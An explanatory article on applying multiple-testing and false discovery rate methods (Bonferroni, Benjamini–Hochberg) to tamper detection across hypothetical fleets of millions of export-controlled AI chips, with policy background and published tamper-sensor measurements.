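# Multiple testing and false discovery control across fleets of millions of governed AI chips

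## What is being tested, and on how many chips?

Multiple testing is the statistical problem that running many tests at once produces many wrong answers by chance. Millions of tests will produce a large number of them even if each test is very accurate. False discovery control methods limit the share of positive results that are wrong. Geneticists routinely use these methods because one experiment may test thousands of genes. A regulator checking every advanced AI chip for tampering would need them too.

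A governed chip is an AI accelerator (a processor built for training and running AI models, usually a GPU) with a mechanism that lets an outside party check that the chip's owner is following a rule. The rule might restrict which country the chip operates in or what software it runs. The outside party could be a government, the manufacturer or an independent body. Most current interest comes from US export controls, which bar the sale of the strongest chips to China. Smugglers get around these controls, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

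### Law and practice in December 2026

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first version required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as regular check-ins with a server or software that authenticates the chip. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

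The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group. The blogger Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Its definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, as well as periodic on-site audits or inventories. Commerce chooses among these options, and one is enough. The Act could therefore become law, and Commerce could carry it out fully, without any chip ever producing an automatic reading that a statistician could test.

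The other passage sets the reporting duty, which has changed in kind. Under the March text, Commerce must write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone somewhere illegal, or when there is evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism. "Credible evidence" implies that somebody has weighed the evidence first, whereas "fails to confirm" covers even a chip that has only stopped responding. The text does allow "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, and this allowance is the only thing in the clause that separates a suspicious chip from a broken one. A later draft, an amendment text of 28 June 2026 from the House Rules Committee (2026), weakens the duty to something the Commerce rule "may include".

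The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defense bill, and his was the last approval it needed, Faisal reports. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final text had not appeared by 4 December, so the wording of the reporting duty is not yet settled. If the final text keeps the March deadlines, exported chips will need a basic mechanism one year after enactment, around the end of 2027. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

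Industry opinion on feasibility is split. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced GPU would need a valid license before it could connect. A false alarm would then do much more harm, since it could stop an honest customer's chip from working.

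Nvidia has meanwhile begun to act on its own. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to run its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool now monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). Those GPUs are the closest thing to a governed fleet that is publicly known, though Nvidia built the tool partly so that customers could monitor the health of their own machines. No publicly known fleet of millions of chips is routinely tested for tampering.

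### What might give tampering away

A tamper signal is any reading that might indicate interference with a chip or its governance mechanism. Four kinds come up most, and each can also have innocent causes. A benign fault is an innocent failure or change that produces a tamper signal.

Failed attestation is the most developed of the four. In attestation, a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement of the firmware and settings it is running, and a verifier compares the statement with a list of approved versions. Converge Digest describes how Fleet Intelligence does this: Nvidia's certificates establish that the signature is genuine, and a remote service compares the result with reference files, one for each approved firmware build. A modified chip should fail. So might an honest chip whose operator installed a new build before the matching reference file was ready. (The "company attestations"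 that appear among the Chip Security Act's options are something else, a company's own assurance about where its chips are.)

A missed check-in is a cruder signal. It occurs when a chip, or the server that holds it, fails to contact an outside party on schedule or at startup. Someone may have disconnected it to hide what it is doing, or the operator may have turned it off, or it may have broken.

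To detect a broken enclosure, a sensor measures some property of a physical barrier around the hardware, such as the electrical resistance of a fine wire mesh. The barrier may surround one chip, a tray or a whole rack. Drilling or opening it changes the reading, but heat, vibration and aging can too.

The last is an implausible location reply. In a delay-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the answer. A signal in optical fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometers away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but cannot make a distant chip seem near, because the signal cannot outrun light. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore rates the method as hard to falsify, though much less precise than GPS. Voltgrid News, relaying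 an assessment by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. The innocent explanation for a late reply is a congested or roundabout network path.

Shipping a chip to a forbidden country breaks the rule even if nobody tampers with the chip and it keeps answering accurately. The reporting clause covers both diversion of this kind and tampering. The statistics are much the same whichever one a test targets, provided the tester chooses beforehand and knows what the readings look like when neither has happened.

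### How many chips, and whose

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, so the estimate is now about a year old.

The 71% is also a share of computing power, not of chips. The underlying dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, counts in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies by the number of chips, so one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Tamper testing depends on the number of chips, since a strong chip and a weak one each need one test. For illustration, if the five companies' average chip were 2.3 times as powerful as everyone else's,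 their 71% of the computing power would be in about 52% of the chips.

The number of physical chips is harder to establish. Epoch estimates volumes mostly from vendors' revenue, supplemented by analysts' estimates and press reports, and gives a median with a range. Its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act could lead to an official register, since it would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of each exported advanced chip, but Rehman points out that this provision is optional.

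Ownership figures also don't show how many chips the law would cover. The Act applies to chips that go to, or move within, a foreign country. Many of the big five's chips are in the United States, but Epoch notes that these companies commonly build data centers abroad. Epoch's method credits a rented chip to the cloud company rather than the AI developer renting it. This is useful because the cloud company generally controls the building and the firmware, and would have to explain a signal.

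### An illustrative fleet

No real data from a governed fleet are available, so the calculations here use an invented fleet of 10 million chips at 100 sites, with 100,000 chips at each. The chips sit in racks of 72, the number of GPUs in Nvidia's large rack systems, which makes about 139,000 racks. Someone has tampered with 1,000 of the chips. These might be spread across all the sites, ten at each, or they might fill fourteen neighboring racks. Each site has about as many chips as Fleet Intelligence monitors in total today.

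Each test reduces a chip's readings to one score. The score follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for an honest chip or 5 for a tampered one. These assumptions favor the tester, and nobody has measured the real values.

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. For one chip in this fleet, the null hypothesis is that nobody has tampered with the chip. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a signal at least as extreme as the one observed. A chip that scores 3 has a p-value of 0.00135, because an untampered chip scores 3 or more about once in 740 tests.

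To act on scores, the tester has to fix a threshold and flag every chip above it. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test flags an untampered chip. Power is the probability that it flags a tampered one. Raising the threshold lowers both:

| Flag if the score exceeds | False alarm rate | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 50% |

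Power always depends on the kind of tampering. An attacker who knows how the score works will look for a method that moves it by less than 5, which would lower every figure in the right-hand column.

The base rate is the share of chips in the fleet that somebody has tampered with, here 1,000 in 10 million, or 1 in 10,000. Ignoring it leads to the most common misreading of a p-value, which is to think that a p-value of 0.00135 makes a chip 99.865% likely to have been tampered with. That p-value corresponds to a score of 3. A score of exactly 3 is about 12 times as likely to come from a tampered chip as from an honest one, but honest chips outnumber tampered ones by 9,999 to 1. The score is therefore evidence of tampering, but the chance that this chip was tampered with is still only about 1 in 820. In this fleet, a chip has to score about 4.34 before it is as likely to be tampered with as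 honest.

Real signals fit this model badly in two ways. First, attestation gives only a pass or a fail. If honest chips fail once in 10,000 attempts, every failure has a p-value of 0.0001, however blatant the tampering. Second, the null hypothesis covers every honest chip, including those with dead network cards and mismatched firmware, so a p-value that accounts only for measurement noise will be far too small. Calculating it correctly requires records of how honest chips malfunction, and nobody has published such records for a governed fleet.

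### Many tests as one family

A family is a set of tests whose errors someone wants to limit together. One round of testing on the illustrative fleet is a family of 10 million tests. If the tester judged the four kinds of signal separately, the family would have 40 million tests, and a year of daily rounds would multiply that by 365.

The tester has to decide which tests to group into one family, because no statistical rule determines the choice. It usually depends on how the results will be used. If one office receives all the flags and has one team of inspectors to send out, the whole fleet is the natural family, because a wasted trip to one site takes time away from another. If each operator instead handled its own flags and was responsible for its own mistakes, there would be a case for one family per operator. But each operator would then have its own allowance of errors, and those allowances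 would add up across the fleet.

The meaning of a score depends on the size of the family. A score above 5 from one chip picked in advance would be startling, because an honest chip scores that high only once in 3.5 million tests. In a round of 10 million tests, though, there is about a 94% chance that at least one honest chip will score above 5, which is the average score of the tampered chips.

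## How many false alarms does a given per-chip rate produce?

The expected number of false alarms is the number of honest chips tested multiplied by the false alarm rate. The table shows this number for the illustrative fleet at two rates. The calculation uses all 10 million chips, because excluding the 1,000 tampered ones would barely change the totals.

| | One round, 1 in 1,000 | One round, 1 in a million | A year of daily rounds, 1 in 1,000 | A year of daily rounds, 1 in a million |
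| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rack (72 chips) | 0.072 | 0.000072 | 26 | 0.026 |
| Site (100,000 chips) | 100 | 0.1 | 36,500 | 37 |
| Fleet (10 million chips) | 10,000 | 10 | 3.65 million | 3,650 |

At a per-chip rate of 1 in 1,000, each rack raises a false alarm about every two weeks and the fleet raises 10,000 a day. At 1 in a million, a rack goes 38 years between false alarms, far longer than anyone would keep it. The office that receives flags from the whole fleet would still get 10 false ones a day, even though an operator with a few racks would think the test flawless.

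Sometimes the chance of any false alarm matters more than the average number. If *n* honest chips err independently, each with false alarm rate *a*, they all pass with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. When *a* is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−na), which depends only on the expected number of false alarms, *na*. An expected number of 0.1 gives a 9.5% chance, 1 gives 63%, and 3 gives 95%. At a rate of 1 in a million, a site has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm in each daily round. The fleet would have a day without a false alarm about once in 60 years.

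The formula requires errors to be independent, but the averages in the table hold even when errors are correlated. An average of ten false alarms a day could mean about ten scattered chips every day, or no alarms for 27 years and then 100,000 in one day when a single fault hits a whole site. Real faults fall somewhere between these extremes.

### More tests and more sensors

A daily test may suit attestation, but a sensor meant to catch someone drilling into an enclosure has to take readings continuously. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on industrial plants, gives the example of a detector that decides every 30 seconds. It makes about 2,880 decisions a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 3 false alarms a day and a rate of 1% produces about 29.

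A per-test false alarm rate means little without knowing how often the test runs. In the illustrative fleet, testing each chip every 30 seconds at a rate of 1 in a million would produce 28,800 false alarms a day, compared with 10 if each chip were tested once a day. Getting back to 10 would require a rate of about 1 in 2.9 billion per test.

Grouping alarms into episodes reduces false alarms a little. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a detector for interference with surveillance cameras that sends at most one notification per episode, which lasts from the first alarm until a clean frame. This stops an hour-long disturbance from producing 120 alarms, but it doesn't reduce alarms from isolated blips on separate chips.

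Extra sensors multiply the number of false alarms in the same way. If a chip has *k* independent sensors and any one can raise a flag, its false alarm rate is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, or nearly *k* times *a*. The four kinds of tamper signal, each with a false alarm rate of 1 in a million a day, would give the fleet 40 false alarms a day.

Designers of governed chips still have a good reason to add sensors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a distributed network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker cannot succeed by defeating just one. If the chip has to guarantee its future behavior, they propose disabling it permanently. With ten such sensors per chip, each with a false alarm rate of 1 in a million per day, false alarms would permanently disable 100 untampered chips a day, or about 0.4%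 of the fleet each year. They also consider enclosures that hold many chips, such as all those in a rack. One sensor per rack at the same rate would raise only about 51 false alarms a year across the fleet, but each would disable 72 chips, so the yearly loss would be 3,650 chips, the same as with one sensor per chip.

The tester could instead require two of the four signals to agree. If the signals were independent, the fleet would then see a false alarm about once in 46 years. But they are not independent, since a power cut, for example, stops both the check-in and the attestation. The rule would also miss any tampering that disturbs only one signal, and an attacker would look for ways to do that.

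### How many of the flags are false

An inspector who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be false. Suppose the tester runs one round at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per chip, which in the illustrative model means flagging every score above about 3.09. At that threshold the test has 97% power, so it flags about 970 of the 1,000 tampered chips. It also flags about 10,000 honest chips, so 91% of the flags are false.

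If *b* is the base rate and *w* the power, the share of alarms that are false is approximately a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + wb]. The next table shows this share at different base rates, for one round at each of the two false-alarm rates.

| Tampered chips in the fleet | Base rate | False share at 1 in 1,000 | False share at 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 0.2% |
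| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 14% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 99.9% | 63% |

Down each column, the test stays the same and the number of false flags hardly changes, but the number of true flags falls. As a rule of thumb, when power is high, about half the flags are false if the tampering rate equals the per-chip false alarm rate, and most are false if tampering is rarer.

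Nobody knows the base rate of tampering in advance, and the number of flags may not reveal it. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, each round usually produces about 10,000 false flags, and that count varies by about 100 through chance alone. If somebody had tampered with 100 chips, they would add about 97 flags, which is within the normal variation between rounds.

Lowering the per-chip false alarm rate to 1 in a million raises the threshold to about 4.75 and cuts power to 60%, so the test misses about 400 of the 1,000 tampered chips in that round. A tester with a fixed threshold has to balance false alarms against missed chips before seeing any results, though some procedures set the threshold from the data.

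The false share also grows as rounds accumulate, because the test keeps flagging honest chips after it has found nearly all the tampered ones. With 1,000 tampered chips and the 1-in-a-million test, only 1.6% of flags in the first round are false. If the noise in the scores is independent from day to day, nearly all the tampered chips will have been flagged within about a week. After a year, the list of flagged chips has about 1,000 true entries and 3,650 false ones, so 78% are false.

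### What one false alarm a year would take

Suppose a regulator allows only one false alarm a year across the whole fleet. Testing 10 million chips daily means 3.65 billion tests a year, so the false alarm rate has to be about 2.7 in 10 billion per chip per day. In the illustrative model, this requires a threshold score of about 6.2, which reduces power in a single round to 11%.

Showing that a real test achieves such a rate is harder still. The usual tool is the "rule of three". If *n* independent trials produce no false alarms, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 3/n. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so at any higher rate a clean record would have less than a 5% chance.

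Establishing a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per day takes 3,000 clean chip-days, or 100 chips for a month. A rate of 1 in a million takes 3 million chip-days, which Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which monitors about 100,000 GPUs, could in principle supply in 30 days. A rate of 2.7 in 10 billion takes 11 billion clean chip-days, or three years of data from the whole illustrative fleet.

Even then, a good test would probably fail the trial. A test with a true rate of exactly one false alarm a year would have only a 5% chance of getting through three years without one. To have a 90% chance, a test would need a true rate of about one false alarm in 28 years. The hardware would also change during the trial. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches.

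Ma and colleagues' camera detector raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of footage containing no tampering. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.33 an hour, or about 8 a day. Ma and colleagues also stress that the absence of an alarm does not prove that a recording is free of tampering, so someone has to confirm it independently. Likewise, a clean chip-day counts towards the total only if somebody knows that the chip was untampered.

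Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate near 1 in a billion has almost certainly extrapolated it. They fit a distribution, such as the bell curve, to the sensor's ordinary readings and calculate what fraction of it lies beyond a threshold that no ordinary reading has come near.

A small departure from the bell curve can produce far more false alarms than the bell curve predicts. Suppose one reading in 100,000 comes from a chip in some disturbed state, with three times the normal spread. A trial of 100,000 readings would contain about one of these, and it would probably look unremarkable. But at a threshold of 6.2 the false alarm rate would be about 700 times the predicted rate, so the fleet would get about 700 false alarms a year instead of one.

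### What researchers have measured

The published measurements come from small numbers of devices, mostly in laboratories. The largest set comes from *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019), which describes a tamper-sensing cover that also supplies a cryptographic key. The cover is a flexible circuit board, 14 centimeters square, containing a mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of electrical capacitances, and a circuit underneath turns 128 readings of the pattern into the key. Drilling through the mesh changes the readings, so the circuit cannot rebuild the key and the device cannot decrypt its data. A false alarm is a failure to rebuild the key when nobody has tampered with the cover.

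Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers in a temperature-controlled room and found an average error rate of at most 0.1% per reading. Each attempt to produce the key uses 128 readings, so at a 0.1% error rate, about 12% of attempts would contain at least one wrong reading if the errors were independent. An error-correcting code has to repair these errors before the circuit can produce the key. Immler and colleagues left their code to a later publication, so the false alarm rate of a finished cover can't be calculated from the 0.1% alone.

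If the code corrects too many wrong readings, it will also correct those caused by an attacker. Temperature changes typically made fewer than three to five of the 128 readings wrong, while a 0.3-millimeter hole made at least 23 wrong. But after the researchers drilled such a hole and reconnected the cut tracks, only 8 readings remained wrong, a few more than temperature changes typically caused. A separate check on the mesh did detect the repaired hole.

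The temperature evidence comes from only three covers, not 115. Immler and colleagues tested them between −20 and +60 °C, with one circuit board and without the resin that would seal a finished product. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) analyzed the data further in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*. Repeated measurements of one cover had a standard deviation of 129 units, but heating from 20 to 60 °C moved readings by up to 1,500 units, or nearly 12 standard deviations. If measurement noise were the only source of variation, a shift that large would be practically impossible. Immler and colleagues used compensation to reduce the drift to below 130 units in a representative group of readings, but the false alarm rate then depends on how well the compensation works in conditions that nobody has tested.

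According to Maringer and Hiller's *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025), designers of such foils want key reconstruction to fail less than once in a million attempts, or even less than once in a billion. These are targets for the error-correcting code, and the paper's analysis concentrates on random measurement noise. If every chip in the illustrative fleet rebuilt its key once a day, a failure rate of one in a million would cause 10 false alarms a day, and a rate of one in a billion would cause about four a year.

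Older enclosures use a battery to keep a sensor powered at all times, including during shipping. Immler and colleagues explain that heat and vibration in transit make these enclosures more prone to false alarms. Suppliers therefore typically send them by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

A radio transmitter and receiver inside a computer case can monitor the whole case, because a foreign object changes how the signal bounces around. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, ran such a system in one working server for 10 days while they varied the load on its processors. A robot pushed a 1-millimeter-thick needle through holes in the lid. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with no false alarms, or at 90 to 108 positions with cheap radios.

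The false alarm count had to be zero, because Staat and colleagues chose the threshold so that none of the normal readings in the experiment would cross it. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand, 10 days without a false alarm on one server would only show a rate below 0.3 a day. At that rate, one sensor on every rack of the illustrative fleet would produce about 42,000 false alarms a day. Staat and colleagues also note that the trial did not cover the temperatures, humidity, vibration and shocks that a device might meet in the supply chain.

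In a follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) used a desktop computer with 250 needle positions and a much narrower band of radio frequencies. They set the threshold with the cooling fan off, so that no untampered reading crossed it. When they turned the fan on, 83% of untampered readings raised an alarm. Raising the threshold to allow for the fan eliminated the false alarms but increased the share of needles missed from 24% to 77%.

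A panel inside the case that changes how it reflects radio waves worked much better. With the panel tuned while the fan was running, the original threshold gave 2.4% false alarms and missed 20% of needles. But 2.4% of the illustrative fleet is still 240,000 chips per round. The experiment had 250 untampered readings, so even zero false alarms would have shown only that the rate was below about 1.2%.

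More recent work on a related problem gives similar figures. *SFPF* (2026) describes a method that identifies wireless devices by their radio emissions to detect swapped hardware. The method mistakenly flagged between 0.33% and 3.33% of known devices, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio. At those rates, checking every chip in the illustrative fleet once would produce between 33,000 and 333,000 false flags. A full measurement takes over two minutes per device, and the method is intended for periodic inspections.

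None of these experiments used an AI accelerator, and nobody appears to have published a false alarm rate measured on one. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays an assessment that on-chip governance mechanisms are at "low technological readiness" and lack functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false positives among their design goals, but the goal does not specify a rate.

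The laboratory figures may also understate the false alarm rate in a data center. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from one of Nvidia's B200 chips at up to 1,200 watts, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure. Temperature drift and a single fan were enough to disturb the sensors in these experiments, and a rack of accelerators has much more heat and moving coolant.

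## How does false discovery rate control work, and what does it gain?

A tester can set the threshold for a whole family of tests instead of for one chip. The classical approach limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false flag in the family. In the simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, the tester divides the acceptable probability by the number of tests and flags only the chips whose p-value is below the result. This works even when the tests are correlated, because the chance of at least one false flag is never more than the sum of the chances of a false flag on each test.

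Spreading a 5% family-wise error rate over the illustrative fleet's 10 million chips means flagging a chip only if its p-value is at most 5 in a billion, which corresponds to a score of at least 5.73. With this threshold, 19 rounds in 20 would have no false flags. But the 1,000 tampered chips score 5 on average, so the test would flag only about 232 of them and miss the other 768.

Such strictness makes sense if one false flag does serious harm, such as permanently disabling a chip, but less so if a flag only sends someone to look. Benjamini and Hochberg made a similar argument about medical trials and drug screening in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). Someone screening thousands of chemicals for a possible drug can accept a few false leads if they don't swamp the follow-up work. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore proposed limiting the share of flags that are false.

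In one round of testing, the false discovery proportion is the share of flagged chips that are honest. If a round flags 50 chips and 5 of them are honest, the proportion is 10%. If a round flags nothing, the proportion is zero by definition. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repeated rounds.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the FDR at or below a level *q* that the tester chooses beforehand. With *N* chips, it has four steps:

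1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with *q*/*N*, the next with 2*q*/*N*, and in general the *i*-th smallest with *iq*/*N*.
3. Find the last chip in the list whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that chip and every chip before it.

Here is an invented example with ten chips and *q* = 10%, so the limits rise in steps of 0.01:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flag? |
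| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.081 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | no | no |

The fifth chip is the last one within its limit, so BH flags the first five, including the fourth, which exceeded its own limit. Bonferroni at 10% would apply the first limit, 0.01, to every chip and flag only two.

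Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their method with a trial of two heart-attack treatments that made 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. At the 5% level, three differences were significant with the Bonferroni correction. With BH, the reduction in deaths, which was the trial's most important claim and had a p-value of 0.0095, was also significant.

An equivalent description of the procedure makes the reason for the sliding limits clearer. Suppose the tester flags every chip with a p-value below a cut-off *t*. Honest chips' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the tester will flag about *Nt* honest chips. If it flags *R* chips in total, the estimated false share is *Nt*/*R*. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure uses the cut-off that flags as many chips as possible while keeping this estimate at or below *q*.

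In the illustrative fleet with *q* = 10%, the cut-off is a p-value of about 8.4 in a million, or a score of 4.30. BH would then flag about 841 chips, of which 757 have been tampered with and 84 are honest. It finds more than three times as many tampered chips as Bonferroni, but with 84 false flags.

BH finds a suitable cut-off from the readings. Choosing one in advance would require knowing the base rate, which nobody does. BH doesn't make the test any better at telling chips apart, and a tester who happened to fix the cut-off at 8.4 in a million in advance would have flagged the same chips. If someone had tampered with 100,000 chips instead of 1,000, BH's cut-off score would fall to about 3.07. If they had tampered with only 10, it would rise to about 5.4.

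### Why the guarantee holds

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most *q* times the share of honest chips. In the illustrative fleet, this bound is 9.999%. They proved it by induction on the number of tests. The textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* gives a shorter proof.

Let *a*(*t*) be the number of honest chips with p-values below *t*, and let *N*₀ be the number of honest chips in the fleet. On average *a*(*t*) is *N*₀*t*, so *a*(*t*)/*t* averages *N*₀ whatever *t* is. At the cut-off that BH chooses, the estimated false share *Nt*/*R* equals *q*, so *R* = *Nt*/*q*. The real false share is then *a*(*t*)/*R* = (*q*/*N*) × *a*(*t*)/*t*. Since *a*(*t*)/*t* averages *N*₀, the real false share averages *qN*₀/*N*.

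This argument assumes that *t* is fixed in advance, but BH picks *t* by looking at the data, so the average might not hold for BH. Suppose we lower *t* gradually from 1 towards 0. At any moment the honest p-values still below *t* are spread evenly between 0 and *t*, so on average half of them lie below *t*/2. Halving *t* therefore halves *a*(*t*) on average, and the ratio *a*(*t*)/*t* stays the same on average. This makes the ratio a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. No rule for when to leave the game can change the gambler's average winnings if the rule uses only what has happened so far. BH is such a rule because it stops at the first cut-off that meets its condition, so the average holds for its cut-off too.

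Neither proof assumes anything about how tampered chips score. If an attacker finds a subtler way to tamper, there will be fewer true flags, but BH will also flag fewer chips overall, and the average false share will stay within *q*. With a fixed threshold, the number of false flags would stay the same while the number of true ones fell, so the false share would rise. The proofs do require the honest chips' p-values to be independent of each other and of the tampered chips' p-values (some kinds of positive correlation are also acceptable), which is a strong assumption for chips that share power, cooling and firmware.

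### What *q* means to an inspector

If each flag leads to one visit, *q* is the largest share of visits that the tester is willing to waste on average. At *q* = 5%, that is one wasted visit for every nineteen useful ones. There is no standard choice of *q*, though 10% is popular according to *False Discovery Rate Control*.

A false discovery rate is much easier to use than a p-value, which doesn't give the probability that a chip has been tampered with. If BH at *q* = 10% flags several hundred chips, a chip picked at random from the list has roughly a 90% chance of having been tampered with. This is a Bayesian statement, because it gives the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence, but the tester doesn't have to guess the base rate beforehand because the readings from millions of other chips replace that guess.

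An inspector usually visits a particular chip, though, not a random one. The probability that a chip with p-value *t* is honest is its local false discovery rate, π₀/*f*(*t*), where π₀ is the honest share of the fleet and *f*(*t*) is the density of p-values near *t* relative to an even spread from 0 to 1. If p-values near *t* are 20 times as dense as an even spread, only about a twentieth of the chips with those p-values are honest.

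In the illustrative fleet, a flagged chip with a score of 5 has a 3.6% chance of being honest, while one that barely makes the list, with a score of 4.30, has a 55% chance. The average across the list is still 10% because it includes many high-scoring chips that are unlikely to be honest. The following table shows the results at other levels, with the Bonferroni correction for comparison.

| Method | Tampered chips found | Honest chips flagged | Chance that the last chip on the list is honest |
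| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 232 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| BH, *q* = 1% | 552 | 6 | 7% |
| BH, *q* = 5% | 697 | 37 | 33% |
| BH, *q* = 10% | 757 | 84 | 55% |
| BH, *q* = 20% | 815 | 204 | 77% |

Going from 10% to 20% would add 178 chips to the list, and 120 of them would be honest.

Part of the reason is what statisticians call the free-rider problem. In the ten-chip example, the fifth chip has a weak p-value of 0.048 and is flagged only because of the very small p-values ranked above it. If the p-values of the first two chips had both been 0.5, BH would have flagged none of the ten.

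Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations and found settings where BH held the FDR at 5% but the last item on the list was false more than 30% of the time. They argue that each flag should be worth following up on its own merits. If the loss from a wasted visit is ω times the gain from finding a tampered chip, following up a flag is worthwhile only if its local false discovery rate is at most 1/(1 + ω).

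If ω is 4, the limit is 20%. In the illustrative fleet, this means stopping at a score of 4.62, which gives a list of 667 chips, 19 of them honest. BH at 10% would add another 174 chips, 65 of them honest, and the losses from those extra visits would be more than twice the gains.

Soloff and colleagues' support line procedure makes a small change to BH that lets it choose where to stop without knowing the base rate. BH goes down the list to the last p-value within its limit, while the support line procedure stops at the p-value furthest below its limit. In the ten-chip example, the third chip's p-value is 0.018 below its limit and the fifth's only 0.002, so the procedure would flag three chips instead of five. If the tests are independent, the chance that the last flag is false is at most the chosen level. That level should be higher than the *q* one would use for BH, because it limits the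 chance of error in the last flag, not the average across all flags.

*Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control* (Mostow and Xiang, 2026) improves on this by first estimating the share of null hypotheses that are true, then relaxing the limits accordingly. BH has similar refinements. These methods help most when a large share of the null hypotheses are false. In a fleet where 9,999 chips in 10,000 are honest, the estimate would be so close to 100% that it would barely change the limits.

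### What the average hides

The guarantee limits the average share of flags that are false over many rounds, and a single round can be much worse. *False Discovery Rate Control* describes 1,000 simulated rounds, each with 3,000 independent tests and 150 real effects, using BH at 10%. The false share averaged 9.5%, but its standard deviation was 3.8 percentage points, so a round with 15% false flags would not have been unusual. Correlation between tests makes the false share vary even more from round to round.

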